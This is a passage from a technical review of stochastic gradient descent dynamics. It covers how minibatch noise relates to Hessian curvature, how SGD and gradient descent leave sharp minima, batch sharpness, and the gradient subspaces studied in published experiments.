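Zhang and colleagues propose a different relationship, which does not depend on the type of loss. Their derivation applies to one fully connected layer:

1. Take two minibatches and pair up images of the same class whose inputs to the layer are similar.
2. Replacing an image by its partner changes the layer's input from a to a + Δa. With weight matrix W, the smallest weight change that has the same effect on the layer's output is (WΔa)aᵀ/|a|².
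3. The gradients of the two images therefore differ by approximately hΔw, where h is the Hessian of the first image's loss and Δw is this weight change written as a vector.
4. Averaging over pairs gives the noise covariance. If the equivalent weight changes are equally large in all directions, with variance σ², and independent between images, the result is

Σ ≈ (σ²/2B) × [average of h²].

The ordinary Hessian, which measures curvature, is the average of h over examples. The noise is an average of squares, so it gives more weight to the examples with the sharpest losses.

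This relationship also limits how fast noise can grow with curvature. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the noise along an eigenvector is at least a constant times λ². If no single example has a curvature above κ, the noise is also at most a constant times κλ. If the noise follows a power law λ^γ down to very small curvatures, γ must therefore be between 1 and 2. The proof assumes that no example's loss curves downward in any direction, although the fitted exponents stayed in this range well before the networks converged.

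Zhang and colleagues also argue that the noise covariance cannot be proportional to the Hessian, because multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies the Hessian by 10 but the covariance by 100. This rules out only a universal constant of proportionality. At a given point, the noise can still be proportional to curvature across directions, with a constant that depends on the loss, as in the formula (2L/B)·G.

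One test of whether noise and curvature share eigenvectors used a convolutional network trained with cross-entropy on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images until it classified all of them correctly. The test covered one weight matrix near the output, with 2,560 entries. For each pair among the 100 sharpest eigenvectors of the curvature, it measured the correlation between the noise components along the two. If noise and curvature shared eigenvectors, every correlation would be zero. The correlations had an average magnitude of 0.066, compared with about 0.2 after a random rotation of the noise covariance.

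The match was weaker among the few sharpest directions, where noise remained noticeably correlated with noise along other eigenvectors. A standard test of whether two matrices have the same eigenvectors could even give a worse result than the random rotation. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the large gaps between the largest curvatures, which magnify these correlations in the test.

### The fitted exponents

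To find γ, Zhang and colleagues plotted noise strength against curvature on logarithmic axes and fitted a straight line, usually to several hundred or more of the sharpest directions in a single layer. The table gives their averages over four runs with ten classes:

| Network and data | Squared loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.96 | 1.14 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.98 | 1.31 |
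| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 1.51 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 | 1.08 |

With three, six or ten classes, the exponents ranged from 0.96 to 1.12 for squared loss and from 1.08 to 1.51 for cross-entropy. The squared-loss results support the proportionality between noise and curvature in Wang and Wu's theory, although these networks applied softmax before the squared error, a step the theory does not include. For cross-entropy, the departure from proportionality varies a lot and is small in the convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

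In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues traced the difference to a few examples with very sharp losses. Most of the curvature in each example's loss lies along one direction. The researchers replaced the largest curvatures of the sharpest examples with their average and suppressed the rest. With squared loss, the relationship between noise and curvature hardly changed. In a cross-entropy network, the exponent fell from about 1.4 to 1. In that network, the examples with the highest curvature must therefore be those whose main direction of curvature aligns most closely with the sharp directions of the whole loss.

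They do not explain why, but logistic regression suggests a reason. Suppose two examples have perpendicular inputs of equal length, and the model gives their correct labels probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. The first example contributes about 10 times as much curvature as the second, but 100 times as much noise, which corresponds to γ = 2. If every eigenvector instead involved both kinds of example equally, noise would be proportional to curvature and γ would be 1. In linear regression with squared error, the curvature from an example does not depend on how well the model fits it, so sharp directions do not get extra noise in this way.

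One layer's exponent also does not describe a whole network. In a fully connected MNIST network with four hidden weight matrices, γ fell from about 1.39 in the matrix nearest the input to 1.11 in the one nearest the output. When Zhang and colleagues combined the four matrices, the points no longer lay on a single line, although the average of h² still predicted the noise well. The exponent changed with the learning rate and batch size but stayed between 1 and 2.

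### Transformers and language models

Zhang and colleagues expect the relationship to hold in transformers, the networks behind language models, but they tested only small fully connected and convolutional networks. The closest measurement on a transformer comes from Liu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Bregman Divergences in Kronecker-Factored Optimizers*. They trained a small transformer with squared loss on 1,000 film-review sentences from SST-2 and examined three of its attention weight matrices. The overlap between the five strongest gradient directions and the five sharpest Hessian directions was 0.75 to 0.90, where 1 means complete overlap. For directions 180 to 200, it was about 0.1.

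Liu and colleagues conclude that gradient covariance is an unreliable guide to curvature in the flatter directions. Sampling may explain part of the drop. They used 200 minibatch gradients, which can span at most 200 directions, and the last 20 are the weakest and hardest to estimate. Small errors can also mix up the eigenvectors of nearly equal curvatures, so overlap can be low within a narrow band even if noise strength follows curvature closely.

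In *Accelerating LLM Pre-Training through Flat-Direction Dynamics Enhancement*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) also found that the main gradient directions largely cover the sharpest Hessian directions in a small version of LLaMA 2. The match was better on one side of each weight matrix than on the other. *Muon Under Gradient Noise and the Limits of Orthogonalization Near Optima* (2026) reports uneven, non-Gaussian noise in six weight matrices of a transformer with fixed parameters, but does not compare the noise with curvature.

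None of these studies gives an exponent for a language model. Theoretical work still relies on γ = 1. For example, *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) proves that noise is proportional to curvature, up to constants, in the model it analyzes.

### What the exponent would do to escape

The exponent has a large effect on the predicted direction of escape by instability. Noise proportional to λ^γ adds loss energy in proportion to λ^(1+γ). The table applies this to the thousand-direction example, with one curvature of 1 and 999 of 0.1. These are calculations, not measurements, and they assume a learning rate far enough above the stability threshold that new energy from the noise dominates:

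| γ | Loss energy, flatter group to sharp direction | Sharp direction's share of loss energy | Squared distance, flatter group to sharp direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9% | 100 |
| 1.1 | 7.9 | 11% | 79 |
| 1.5 | 3.2 | 24% | 32 |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 10 |

Training with cross-entropy may therefore leave a minimum along sharper directions than the squared-loss theory predicts. The change would be slight at the convolutional CIFAR-10 network's exponent of 1.08, but at the fully connected network's 1.51, the sharp direction's share would more than double. The flatter group would still account for most of the squared distance even at γ = 2, so an experiment that recorded only distance could miss the shift.

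The effect is stronger when curvatures are more widely spread. With one sharp direction of curvature 1 and 99,900 flat directions of curvature 0.01, the flat directions together again receive about 10 times as much loss energy as the sharp one at γ = 1. The two amounts are about equal at γ = 1.5, and at γ = 2 the sharp direction receives about 10 times as much as the flat directions together.

Applying the measured exponents to a real escape involves some guesswork, because they describe single layers at fixed parameters, whereas escape happens along eigenvectors of the whole network while the parameters move. Close to an interpolating minimum, each example's gradient is its Hessian times the displacement from the minimum, so the shape of the noise also depends on the direction of that displacement.

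With cross-entropy, there may be no minimum at finite weights for SGD to leave, because a network that classifies every training example correctly can usually keep lowering the loss by enlarging its weights. In logistic regression with confident predictions, an example's loss and curvature are both roughly proportional to 1 − q, where q is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. When the loss rises tenfold, the curvature therefore rises about tenfold too, and a calculation that assumes fixed curvatures no longer applies.

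## Experiments that start at a minimum and record the way out

To test escape direction directly, Wang and Wu started at a known minimum, set the learning rate high enough for the parameters to leave, and measured how much of the displacement lay along the sharpest eigenvectors and how much along the rest. They did this first for linear regression, where the assumptions of their theory nearly hold, and then for two image classifiers.

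### A regression problem that fits the theory

The regression problem had 100,000 examples and 1,000 dimensions. Wang and Wu drew Gaussian inputs that gave one direction a high curvature and the other 999 the same lower curvature. SGD and GD both started at random points about 0.007 from the minimum. Each used its own learning rate, set by the formulas given earlier.

For GD, the loss-energy ratio D fell exponentially toward zero, so almost all the rise in loss came from the sharpest direction, while for SGD, D stayed large. Wang and Wu also varied the lower curvature, which changes the *effective rank*, the sum of the squared curvatures divided by the square of the largest curvature. The effective rank ranges from 1, when a single direction has all the curvature, to 1,000, when every direction has the same curvature. Their escape theorem gives a lower bound on D of roughly the effective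 rank minus 1, and in the simulation D rose with the effective rank.

The thousand-direction example from earlier sections is one of these problems, apart from an overall scale that does not affect the ratios. The table solves the same recursion for three values of the lower curvature, with the highest set to 1. The last column gives the average loss energies of a random displacement, like the one at the start of each run, as a ratio:

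| Curvature of the 999 flatter directions | Effective rank minus 1 | D for SGD once it settles | D for a random displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.032 | 1 | 1.8 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 14 | 100 |
| 0.316 | 100 | 110 | 316 |

SGD's displacement shifts toward the sharp direction during the escape. GD's displacement does too, but it keeps shifting until it lies almost entirely along that direction.

The simulation tests whether the algebra is correct more than whether it applies to networks. Gaussian inputs make the noise follow the curvature, and the loss in linear regression is exactly quadratic at any distance from the minimum. Both assumptions could fail in a network.

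### VGG-19 and ResNet-110

For the network test, Wang and Wu used all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and two standard architectures: VGG-19, with 20.1 million parameters, and ResNet-110, with 1.7 million. They left out batch normalization, weight decay, dropout and data augmentation. They trained each network by SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 32 until the loss fell below 0.0001, and treated the result as the minimum. From there they ran 50 SGD escapes and compared them with GD. They tuned the learning rates so that both methods left the minimum.

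The experiments recorded how much of the displacement from the minimum lay within the k sharpest eigenvectors and how much lay outside them. For the values of k tried, SGD's displacement had significant components outside the sharpest directions, while GD tended to leave along much sharper ones. This is direct evidence that the two methods leave minima of real networks in different directions, but it does not establish why.

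In the VGG-19 experiment, GD and SGD differed in learning rate as well as noise, so the noise alone may not explain their different escape directions. In the thousand-direction example, GD and small-batch SGD still left in different directions when both used the same learning rate. Running SGD at GD's learning rate would show whether this also happens with VGG-19.

The measure of direction is also cruder than in the regression problem. Wang and Wu used plain distance instead of loss energy to save computation, so movement along zero-curvature directions also counts as flat, although the escape theorem does not cover it. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and each network has ten outputs, so at most 500,000 directions can have positive curvature at an interpolating minimum. At least 19.6 million directions in VGG-19 therefore have zero curvature at such a minimum.

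Errors in the eigenvectors can also add to the flat component. Wang and Wu again estimated the eigenvectors from only 2,000 images and kept them fixed during the escape. Any movement along sharp directions that these estimates miss is counted in the flat component. GD's measurements have the same problem, so this alone is unlikely to explain the difference between GD and SGD.

### What a random direction would look like

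In a space with millions of dimensions, almost any displacement lies mostly outside a few chosen directions. For a random displacement of VGG-19's parameters, the component in the span of the ten sharpest eigenvectors would typically be about 1/1,400 of the total length. For ResNet-110, it would be about 1/400.

We would therefore expect a large flat component from a method with no preference between sharp and flat directions. If an SGD run had just 1% of its squared displacement within VGG-19's ten sharpest directions, that would be about 20,000 times the random share, or 500 times if we count only the 500,000 directions that could have positive curvature. Such a run would strongly favor sharp directions, but on a plot of the two lengths it would appear to leave along flat ones.

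Comparing SGD with GD avoids this problem because both methods move in the same space. GD concentrated its displacement in the sharpest directions much more than SGD did, and this difference cannot be due to the number of dimensions.

### The missing control

The experiment also needs to test GD with added noise that is equally strong in all directions and has the same total variance as minibatch noise. Without this test, we cannot tell whether SGD's flat component comes from the shape of minibatch noise or would appear with any noise.

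Wu and colleagues defined a suitable control for their theory of escape speed. Its covariance is 2Lσ²/B in every direction, where σ² is the average curvature. Like minibatch noise, it grows with the loss, so the only difference is in the shape. Applying it to the thousand-direction example, at the same learning rate of 0.36 and a batch size of one, gives the following results. These are calculations, not measurements:

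| Noise | Growth in average loss per step | Sharpest direction's share of loss energy | Sharpest direction's share of squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to curvature | × 2.33 | 6.8% | 0.7% |
| Equal in all directions | × 2.26 | 0.7% | 0.07% |

In this calculation, aligning the noise with curvature makes the sharpest direction's share about ten times larger. SGD leaves along flatter directions than GD because it has noise, and it would leave along even flatter ones if the noise were not aligned. The difference between aligned and unaligned noise should be greater in a large network, because noise of equal strength in every direction would mostly push the parameters along zero-curvature directions. If the calculation carries over, the control in Wang and Wu's experiment would show a larger flat component than SGD.

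Kamber and Parhi (2025) tested the stability limit more cleanly, for GD alone, in *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization*. They derived an exact formula for the largest curvature, λ₁, at any minimum when a product of several matrices has to match a target matrix. This let them compare the learning rate directly with 2/λ₁ and confirm that GD escapes when the learning rate is above this limit. They started GD with a displacement along the sharpest eigenvector, so the experiment tests when GD leaves but not which direction it would take from a random start.

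### Escapes driven by noise alone

Wu and colleagues removed the difference in learning rate that complicates Wang and Wu's comparison. They ran GD until it had nearly converged, then switched to SGD at the same learning rate. The minimum was stable for GD, so only minibatch noise could drive the parameters out. In 200 runs on small models, SGD reached a region of high loss within ten steps. It also escaped exponentially fast on VGG-19 and ResNet-110. They recorded only the loss, not the direction of escape.

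*The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* includes the control that Wang and Wu's experiment lacks, although it too measures something other than direction. It compares noises of different shapes using the indicator Tr(HΣ), the sum over all eigenvectors of the curvature multiplied by the noise variance. In the continuous approximation, with the learning rate absorbed into Σ, the average loss changes at a rate of

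−|∇L|² + ½Tr(HΣ).

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the noise term alone determines how fast the loss starts to rise. In the two-parameter bowl, with curvatures of 1 and 0.1 and a total noise variance of 1, the indicator is 0.55 for equal noise, 0.92 for noise proportional to curvature, and 1 if all the noise is along the sharp direction. The differences can be far greater in a large network. If one direction in 10,000 has all the curvature, equal noise puts only a ten-thousandth of its variance where the loss rises.

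The main experiment used a small convolutional network with 11,330 parameters and 1,200 clothing images from Fashion-MNIST, 200 of them with random labels. The researchers ran GD for 3,000 steps, until the network classified every training image correctly. From that point they compared several methods at a learning rate of 0.07, using a batch size of 20 where a method needed minibatches:

- SGD escaped. So did GD with noise along the 20 strongest directions of the minibatch noise, along the 20 sharpest directions of the Hessian, or along the single sharpest direction.
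- GD without noise remained trapped. Adding noise equally in all directions did not free it, even at the same total variance as minibatch noise. Nor did noise that kept each parameter's own variance but removed the correlations between parameters.

Larger tests with VGG-11, which has 9.75 million parameters, gave consistent results on CIFAR-10 and on the house-number images of SVHN. These tests did not include the three methods that concentrate noise in a few leading directions, because those methods would have taken too much computation.

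The experiments provide good evidence that the shape of the noise affects how readily SGD leaves a sharp minimum, because the main comparisons used the same learning rate and total variance. They also show that noise along the sharpest direction is enough for SGD to escape. When all the noise is in that direction, the first push must be along it, but later movement can go elsewhere because the gradient changes as the parameters move and the researchers updated the sharpest direction during the run.

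Whether the other methods were "trapped" depends on what counts as leaving. The researchers tracked accuracy and the average rise in loss after a small random disturbance. In the Fashion-MNIST network, the 140th largest curvature was only about 1% of the largest, so noise of equal strength in every direction put almost 99% of its variance into directions flatter than that. The parameters may therefore have moved far along directions of nearly zero curvature without escaping by either measure.

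The indicator cannot identify the escape direction. Shortly after leaving a minimum, the average squared displacement along each eigenvector is proportional to the noise variance there, and the loss energy is proportional to curvature times variance. Tr(HΣ) gives the total of these loss energies but not how they are divided among directions. In the thousand-direction example, the indicators for the two noises in the table above differ by only 8%, yet the sharpest direction's share differs about tenfold. The indicator also describes only the start of the escape. In a bowl with constant noise, the average loss eventually levels off at a quarter of the total variance, whatever the shape of the noise.

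A smaller experiment did plot the paths, on a two-parameter surface with a sharp minimum at (1, 1) and a flat one at (−1, −1). Each method took 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.005, in each of 100 runs. The method with noise along the sharpest direction reached the flat minimum most often. But the surface's formula gives the sharp basin a curvature of 200 along the straight line between the two minima and 20 at right angles to it, so the sharpest direction points directly at the flat minimum. Noise along that direction therefore has an advantage unrelated to curvature. Rotating the sharp basin by 90 degrees would test the two effects separately.

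### When a direction has no curvature

Corlouer and Mace (2024), in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, concluded that SGD leaves preferentially along non-degenerate directions, meaning those with nonzero curvature. This seems to contradict Wang and Wu. Their models have one or two parameters and output Q(w)x, where x is a Gaussian input and Q is a polynomial in the parameters w. The targets are pure noise, so the best output is zero and the average loss is Q(w)², apart from constants.

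They compared two landscapes:

- L = (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁²
- L = (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴

In both landscapes, every point on the line w₁ = 0 is a minimum, and the loss is flattest around the origin. In the first, the curvature across the line is 2w₂⁴, which is positive everywhere except at the origin. In the second, it is zero all along the line, because the loss rises only with the fourth power of w₁.

Corlouer and Mace ran SGD 1,000 times on each landscape. On the first, the parameters moved along the line toward the origin, slowing as they approached it. On the second, they stayed near the point where they had reached the line, although no barrier separated them from the origin.

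The difference comes from x∇Q, the gradient of the model's output. Each example's gradient is its error times x∇Q. Because the targets are random, the errors don't disappear at the minimum, so whether there is noise depends on ∇Q. On the line in the first landscape, ∇Q is (w₂², 0), which points straight across the line. Minibatches therefore push the parameters off the line, where the average loss slopes both toward the origin and back to the line. As these two movements repeat, the parameters zigzag toward the origin. In the second landscape, ∇Q is zero on the line, so every minibatch gradient is zero whatever the errors. Corlouer and Mace showed that, for models of this form, the noise covariance near such a minimum is proportional to the Hessian.

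The contradiction is mostly a matter of terminology. Wang and Wu's flatter directions have positive curvature, so Corlouer and Mace would call them non-degenerate. Both accounts imply that SGD gets no push along a zero-curvature direction at the minimum itself. Each minimum in the two landscapes has at most one direction of positive curvature, so experiments on them cannot show how SGD divides its displacement between a sharp direction and a flatter one. In the first landscape, SGD eventually covered most of its distance along the degenerate direction, even though each push was across it.

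Corlouer and Mace also studied a one-parameter landscape, (w + w₀)²(w − w₀)⁴, with an ordinary minimum at −w₀ and a degenerate one at w₀. With w₀ = 1.8, a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 20, almost all of the 10,000 runs were in the degenerate basin after 500 steps. They describe this as crossing a barrier after a rare batch.

Escape by instability is a more likely explanation. The gradient that Corlouer and Mace give implies a curvature of 32w₀⁴ at the ordinary minimum, or 336, while GD becomes unstable above 2/η = 200. This would explain why batch size had little effect and why the sharpness of the minimum mattered more than the height of the barrier. At this learning rate, the curvature reaches GD's limit at w₀ = 1.58, close to the value of about 1.6 that they report w₀ had to exceed for escape. Their loss formula contains a factor of ½ that would halve the curvature, but the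 observed threshold fits the larger value if those runs used the same learning rate.

When they made both minima degenerate, no run escaped from the less degenerate one. Instability cannot start there, because the curvature is zero.

### Later experiments on networks

*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to networks that multiply several weight matrices together. These networks learn the singular values of a target matrix roughly from largest to smallest. Singular values measure how strongly the matrix acts in different directions. In a continuous model of SGD, the noise associated with each singular value peaks before the network has fully learned it, then falls to zero. If the labels are noisy, some gradient noise remains. The experiments agreed qualitatively with the model even when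 the weights violated its simplifying assumptions. This supports the idea that SGD has no noise to push it out of an interpolating minimum, but a continuous model cannot show the instability that appears at large learning rates.

*NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD* (2024) trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST using SGD until training settled, then continued with either SGD or natural gradient descent (NGD). NGD multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which makes steps larger in directions where the gradient is usually small. After the switch to NGD, the local learning coefficient, which is lower at more degenerate points, often increased. Raising SGD's learning rate did not have this effect. The result is consistent with SGD remaining in a degenerate region because its steps along the flat directions are too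 small. However, the coefficient depends only on the parameters' current position, so it doesn't show how they got there.

*Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* is closer to Wang and Wu's measurement. The researchers started 1,000 SGD runs from one trained point and projected the displacements onto the Hessian's eigenvectors. In their vision and language models, the spread between runs leveled off along sharp directions but kept growing along nearly flat ones. Their theory for this pattern assumes that the learning rate is below 1/λ₁ and that sharp directions remain stable, so it describes slow drift around a minimum, not escape by instability.

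Their formula implies that whether SGD moves farther along sharp or flat directions can depend on the length of the run. They assume that the noise variance along an eigenvector with curvature λ is γ(λ + ε), where γ is a constant and ε is a small term that keeps the noise above zero when the curvature is zero. For a small learning rate η, the variance of the displacement along a sharp direction levels off at about ηγ/2. Along a zero-curvature direction it grows as γη²εn, where n is the number of steps, and becomes the larger of the two after about 1/(2ηε) steps. With η = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, this takes 50,000 steps. If ε were exactly zero, as on Corlouer and Mace's line of minima, the variance along the zero-curvature direction would never become larger.

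There are millions of nearly flat directions, so the combined displacement along them could exceed the displacement along the sharp ones much sooner than the displacement along any single flat direction would. Some of the flat component in a slow escape from a VGG-19 minimum could therefore be ordinary drift. Running SGD for the same number of steps at a stable learning rate would measure how much.

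## Observations of full training runs

The escape experiments all started at or near a chosen minimum. Ordinary training starts from random weights, and the loss is still falling for most of a run, so there is usually no minimum to leave. Researchers can still observe which curvatures stop rising, which way the gradients point and how far the parameters spread along each eigenvector. In full-batch GD, the reference case, λ₁ rises to about 2/η and the parameters oscillate along the sharpest eigenvectors. Under SGD, λ₁ stops rising at a lower value.

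### Batch sharpness

Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, looked for a quantity that does stop at 2/η under SGD. Their *batch sharpness* is the curvature that an SGD step meets on its own minibatch. If L_B is the loss on a minibatch and H_B is the Hessian of that loss, then

batch sharpness = [average of ∇L_Bᵀ H_B ∇L_B] / [average of |∇L_B|²],

where both averages run over the possible minibatches at fixed parameters. An SGD step changes the loss on the minibatch that produced it by approximately

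−η|∇L_B|² + ½η²∇L_Bᵀ H_B ∇L_B.

When batch sharpness equals 2/η, a step on average leaves the loss on its own examples unchanged. Above that value, the average step overshoots so far that it raises this loss.

In the two-example bowl with a batch of one, batch sharpness is 1.1, while λ₁ is 1. In the thousand-direction example, λ₁ is still 1, but if the displacement is equally large in every direction and the inputs are Gaussian, batch sharpness is about 101 for a batch of one and about 10 for a batch of ten. Setting these values equal to 2/η gives learning rates of 0.020 and 0.19, close to the stability limits calculated earlier. With small batches, batch sharpness therefore depends more on the sum of the curvatures than on the largest one. With a full batch, it is the curvature along the full gradient, which cannot exceed λ₁.

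Andreyev and Beneventano trained a fully connected network, a five-layer convolutional network and a ResNet-14 on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images. Batch sharpness rose during training and then hovered around 2/η, whatever the batch size. At that point λ₁ also stopped rising, but at a lower level, and smaller batches made that level lower still. Above a certain batch size, λ₁ approached its full-batch value.

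However, a quantity can stay at 2/η without indicating anything about curvature. When SGD is moving around a minimum and the average loss has leveled off, the same expansion, applied to the full loss, implies that the average of ∇L_Bᵀ H ∇L_B, divided by |∇L|², is about 2/η. Andreyev and Beneventano illustrate this with a one-parameter problem in which every example has curvature 1, so batch sharpness is always 1 and SGD diverges only when η exceeds 2. The ratio is still 2/η at every stable learning rate, because the noise adjusts it.

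They therefore changed the settings during training, using 32,000 images. Raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch caused a spike in the loss, after which batch sharpness settled at the new 2/η. λ₁ had been below both the old and the new limit, so a rule based on λ₁ alone would have predicted no spike. When they made the change before batch sharpness had reached 2/η, no spike followed. Lowering the learning rate let the curvatures rise again, but λ₁ ended lower than it would have with the smaller rate throughout.

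These interventions are stronger evidence than the plateau. Andreyev and Beneventano also proved that, on a quadratic approximation, the average squared minibatch gradient grows exponentially if batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by more than a small margin, even when λ₁ is below 2/η. They tested only image classifiers, mostly at fixed learning rates and without momentum.

### The noise kernel norm in networks

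The noise kernel norm K, which is 0 without minibatch noise and 1 where the noise makes a linear model unstable, gives a similar but not identical picture. Agarwala and Pennington calculated it exactly for a fully connected network training on 2,500 MNIST images with squared error. With a batch of one, there were three kinds of run:

- At small learning rates, K stayed well below 1 and the loss fell slowly.
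- At intermediate rates, K rose above 1, came back down and settled below 1, while the loss fell quickly.
- At large rates, K stayed above 1 for a long time and the loss fell slowly. At the largest rates, training diverged.

After 480 passes through the data, K was between 0.7 and 0.9 over a wide range of learning rates. The lowest training losses came at K values of 0.6 to 0.8. At small batch sizes, the largest curvature predicted the final loss poorly, even when multiplied by the learning rate. At large batch sizes, the largest curvature settled at 2/η, as in GD.

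For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the exact calculation would have needed a matrix with 500,000 rows, so K was estimated from the sum of the curvatures, with a correction for momentum. The estimate stayed of order 1 while the starting learning rate varied by a factor of 100, and test error was lowest when its median was between 0.4 and 0.8. These results are weaker support because the estimate leaves out the extra weight that K gives to curvatures near 2/η. The learning rate schedule alone also accounts for most of the fall in K late in training.

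Agarwala and Pennington point out that progress is slow along only one eigenvector at the full-batch edge, whereas near the other edge, K = 1, noise slows progress along all of them. This matches the recursion for loss energy, in which all directions of positive curvature eventually grow or shrink together.

### The stochastic sharpness gap

Liao and colleagues explain the low plateau of λ₁ through a single direction. They take the self-stabilization equations for GD, with α and β as before, and add minibatch noise to x, the displacement along the sharpest eigenvector. The argument has two steps:

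1. For the sharpness to stop drifting, the average of x² must be 2α/β, the same as in GD.
2. Noise with variance σ² along the sharpest eigenvector adds η²σ² to the average of x² at every step. The rest of the update must remove this amount, so it has to shrink x, which requires a sharpness below 2/η.

Together these give a gap between 2/η and the average sharpness of approximately

ηβσ²/(4α).

σ² is proportional to 1/B, so the gap should be too. Liao and colleagues tested this on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, which makes 2/η equal to 200. In a fully connected network, the sharpness settled at 207.8 with GD, 207.4 with a batch size of 1,000 and 190.8 with a batch size of 50. In a convolutional network, it settled at 202 with GD and 131 with a batch size of 50.

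For the fully connected network, the gap fell as B to the power −1.27, while the theory predicts −1. This exponent depends on measuring the gap from GD's own plateau, because the sharpness at a batch size of 1,000 was still above 200. The measured noise along the sharpest eigenvector fell as B to the power −1.21. Liao and colleagues also found that βσ² followed the gap across batch sizes, but only after they scaled it to match at a batch size of 50. They did not confirm the predicted size of the gap, which depends heavily on how one measures α.

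The convolutional network is outside the range where the formula is accurate. At a sharpness of 131, the GD part of each step multiplies x by −0.31, but the derivation assumes a factor close to −1. Solving the second step without this approximation gives the noise needed to hold the sharpness at 131. For that amount of noise, the formula predicts a sharpness of about 155.

### One direction or many

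The three accounts explain the instability differently. Liao and colleagues attribute it to noise along one eigenvector, and their proof assumes that the second-largest curvature stays below the limit by some margin. K depends on every curvature, while batch sharpness measures curvature along the minibatch gradients, whose directions change from step to step.

The first two observations conflict less than they seem to. With squared error, the noise along the sharpest eigenvector grows with the total loss, and every direction of positive curvature contributes to that loss. One direction may therefore control where λ₁ stops while many directions contribute to the noise.

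Training settles with K somewhat below its limit but batch sharpness at its own limit. This may be partly because the two quantities weight examples differently. For a batch of one near an interpolating minimum, batch sharpness averages the squared lengths of the output gradients, giving more weight to examples with large loss gradients. The simplest approximation to K uses the unweighted average. If the squared lengths have a standard deviation of half their mean and are unrelated to the errors, batch sharpness is 25% above the unweighted average, so it reaches 2/η when the approximate K is only 0.8. No one appears to have measured both quantities in the same run to check this.

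Studies disagree about how SGD affects the growth of curvature. According to Liao and colleagues, descent raises the sharpness at the same average rate under SGD as under GD until the oscillation becomes large. Agarwala and Pennington analyzed a model whose outputs are quadratic in the parameters and found that small batches slow the rise, especially for the largest curvatures, an effect they call conservative sharpening. A low λ₁ could then result partly from slow growth, not only from a lower limit. Andreyev and Beneventano likewise found that the plateau depends on the history of the run, and that no single power law describes the gap across their networks and learning rates.

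They also compared SGD at a batch size of 16 with GD plus artificial noise. When the noise came from randomly reweighting the training examples, λ₁ leveled off well below 2/η, as in SGD. It did not do so with Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions, or with noise that kept only the diagonal of the minibatch covariance. They concluded that the changing minibatch Hessians are essential, and that adding noise to the gradient is not enough.

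This result is weak evidence against Liao and colleagues, who add noise to the gradient and predict a gap between λ₁ and 2/η. Noise of equal strength in every direction puts very little along the sharpest eigenvector, so their formula would predict almost no gap for it. The diagonal noise probably also puts less there than real minibatches do. A decisive test would add Gaussian noise with the full minibatch covariance. If λ₁ still rose to 2/η, variation in the minibatch Hessians would have to be the cause of the gap in SGD.

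### Where the gradients point

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, trained classifiers with SGD and calculated the share of the full gradient's squared length that lay along the k sharpest eigenvectors, where k is the number of classes. The share started small and soon rose close to 1 in a fully connected network on MNIST and in a convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. These measurements seem at first to show that SGD moves mostly in sharp directions.

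In a wider range of cases, they used a test that needs less computation, the cosine of the angle between the gradient g and Hg, the Hessian multiplied by the gradient. The average cosine ranged from 0.86 for networks with random labels to 0.99 for a regression task. They estimate that a random vector in the space spanned by the ten sharpest directions would give about 0.87, while a random vector in the whole parameter space would give almost zero. The space spanned by the ten sharpest eigenvectors changed little over long periods, although individual eigenvectors sometimes rotated within it, while the space spanned by the next ten changed quickly.

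Gur-Ari and colleagues suggested that learning might take place mostly in this small space. But the gradient emphasizes sharp directions even more than the loss does. Near a minimum, each direction contributes λ²w² to the gradient's squared length and λw² to the loss energy.

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) give an example with two parameters and two training examples in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* The full loss is ½(1000x² + y²). One training example's loss adds 100xy to this, and the other's subtracts 100xy. At η = 0.0001, the GD part of each step multiplies x by 0.9 and y by 0.9999, while the choice of example moves x up or down by 0.01y. The typical size of x soon settles at about 2.3% of y. The sharp direction, x, then accounts for 0.05% of the squared distance from the minimum, 34% of the loss and 99.8% of the squared gradient. Almost all of the gradient therefore points along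 x, even though the parameters must move mostly along y to reach the minimum.

Full-batch GD on the same loss leaves x near zero, so its gradient soon points along y. Song and colleagues found the same contrast in a fully connected network trained on 5,000 MNIST images. When they switched from SGD to GD at step 20,000, the part of the gradient in the ten sharpest directions immediately dropped to almost zero, and it returned just as abruptly when they switched from GD to SGD. The sharpness was below the stability limit in these runs, so minibatch noise, not self-stabilization, kept the gradient in sharp directions. SGD and GD followed nearly the same path despite this difference in their gradients.

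### Removing one part of each step

Song and colleagues then tested whether the sharp part of the gradient helps training. They first trained with SGD until the sharp part had, on a running average, more than 95% of the full gradient's length. The sharp and flat parts are perpendicular, so at exactly 95% the flat part still has 31% of the length. From that point, one version of SGD kept only the part of each step in the span of the k sharpest eigenvectors, and the other, Bulk-SGD, removed that part. They recalculated the eigenvectors at every step.

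The experiments used squared error and a constant learning rate on three tasks: the MNIST network, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a transformer that classified the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences from SST-2. In all three, training confined to the sharp directions stopped making progress, and the loss rose slowly in the long run. Bulk-SGD, which removes those directions from each update, lowered the loss about as well as ordinary SGD. The switch from ordinary SGD to these restricted updates came at a training accuracy of about 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer, so this behavior is not limited to the neighborhood of a minimum.

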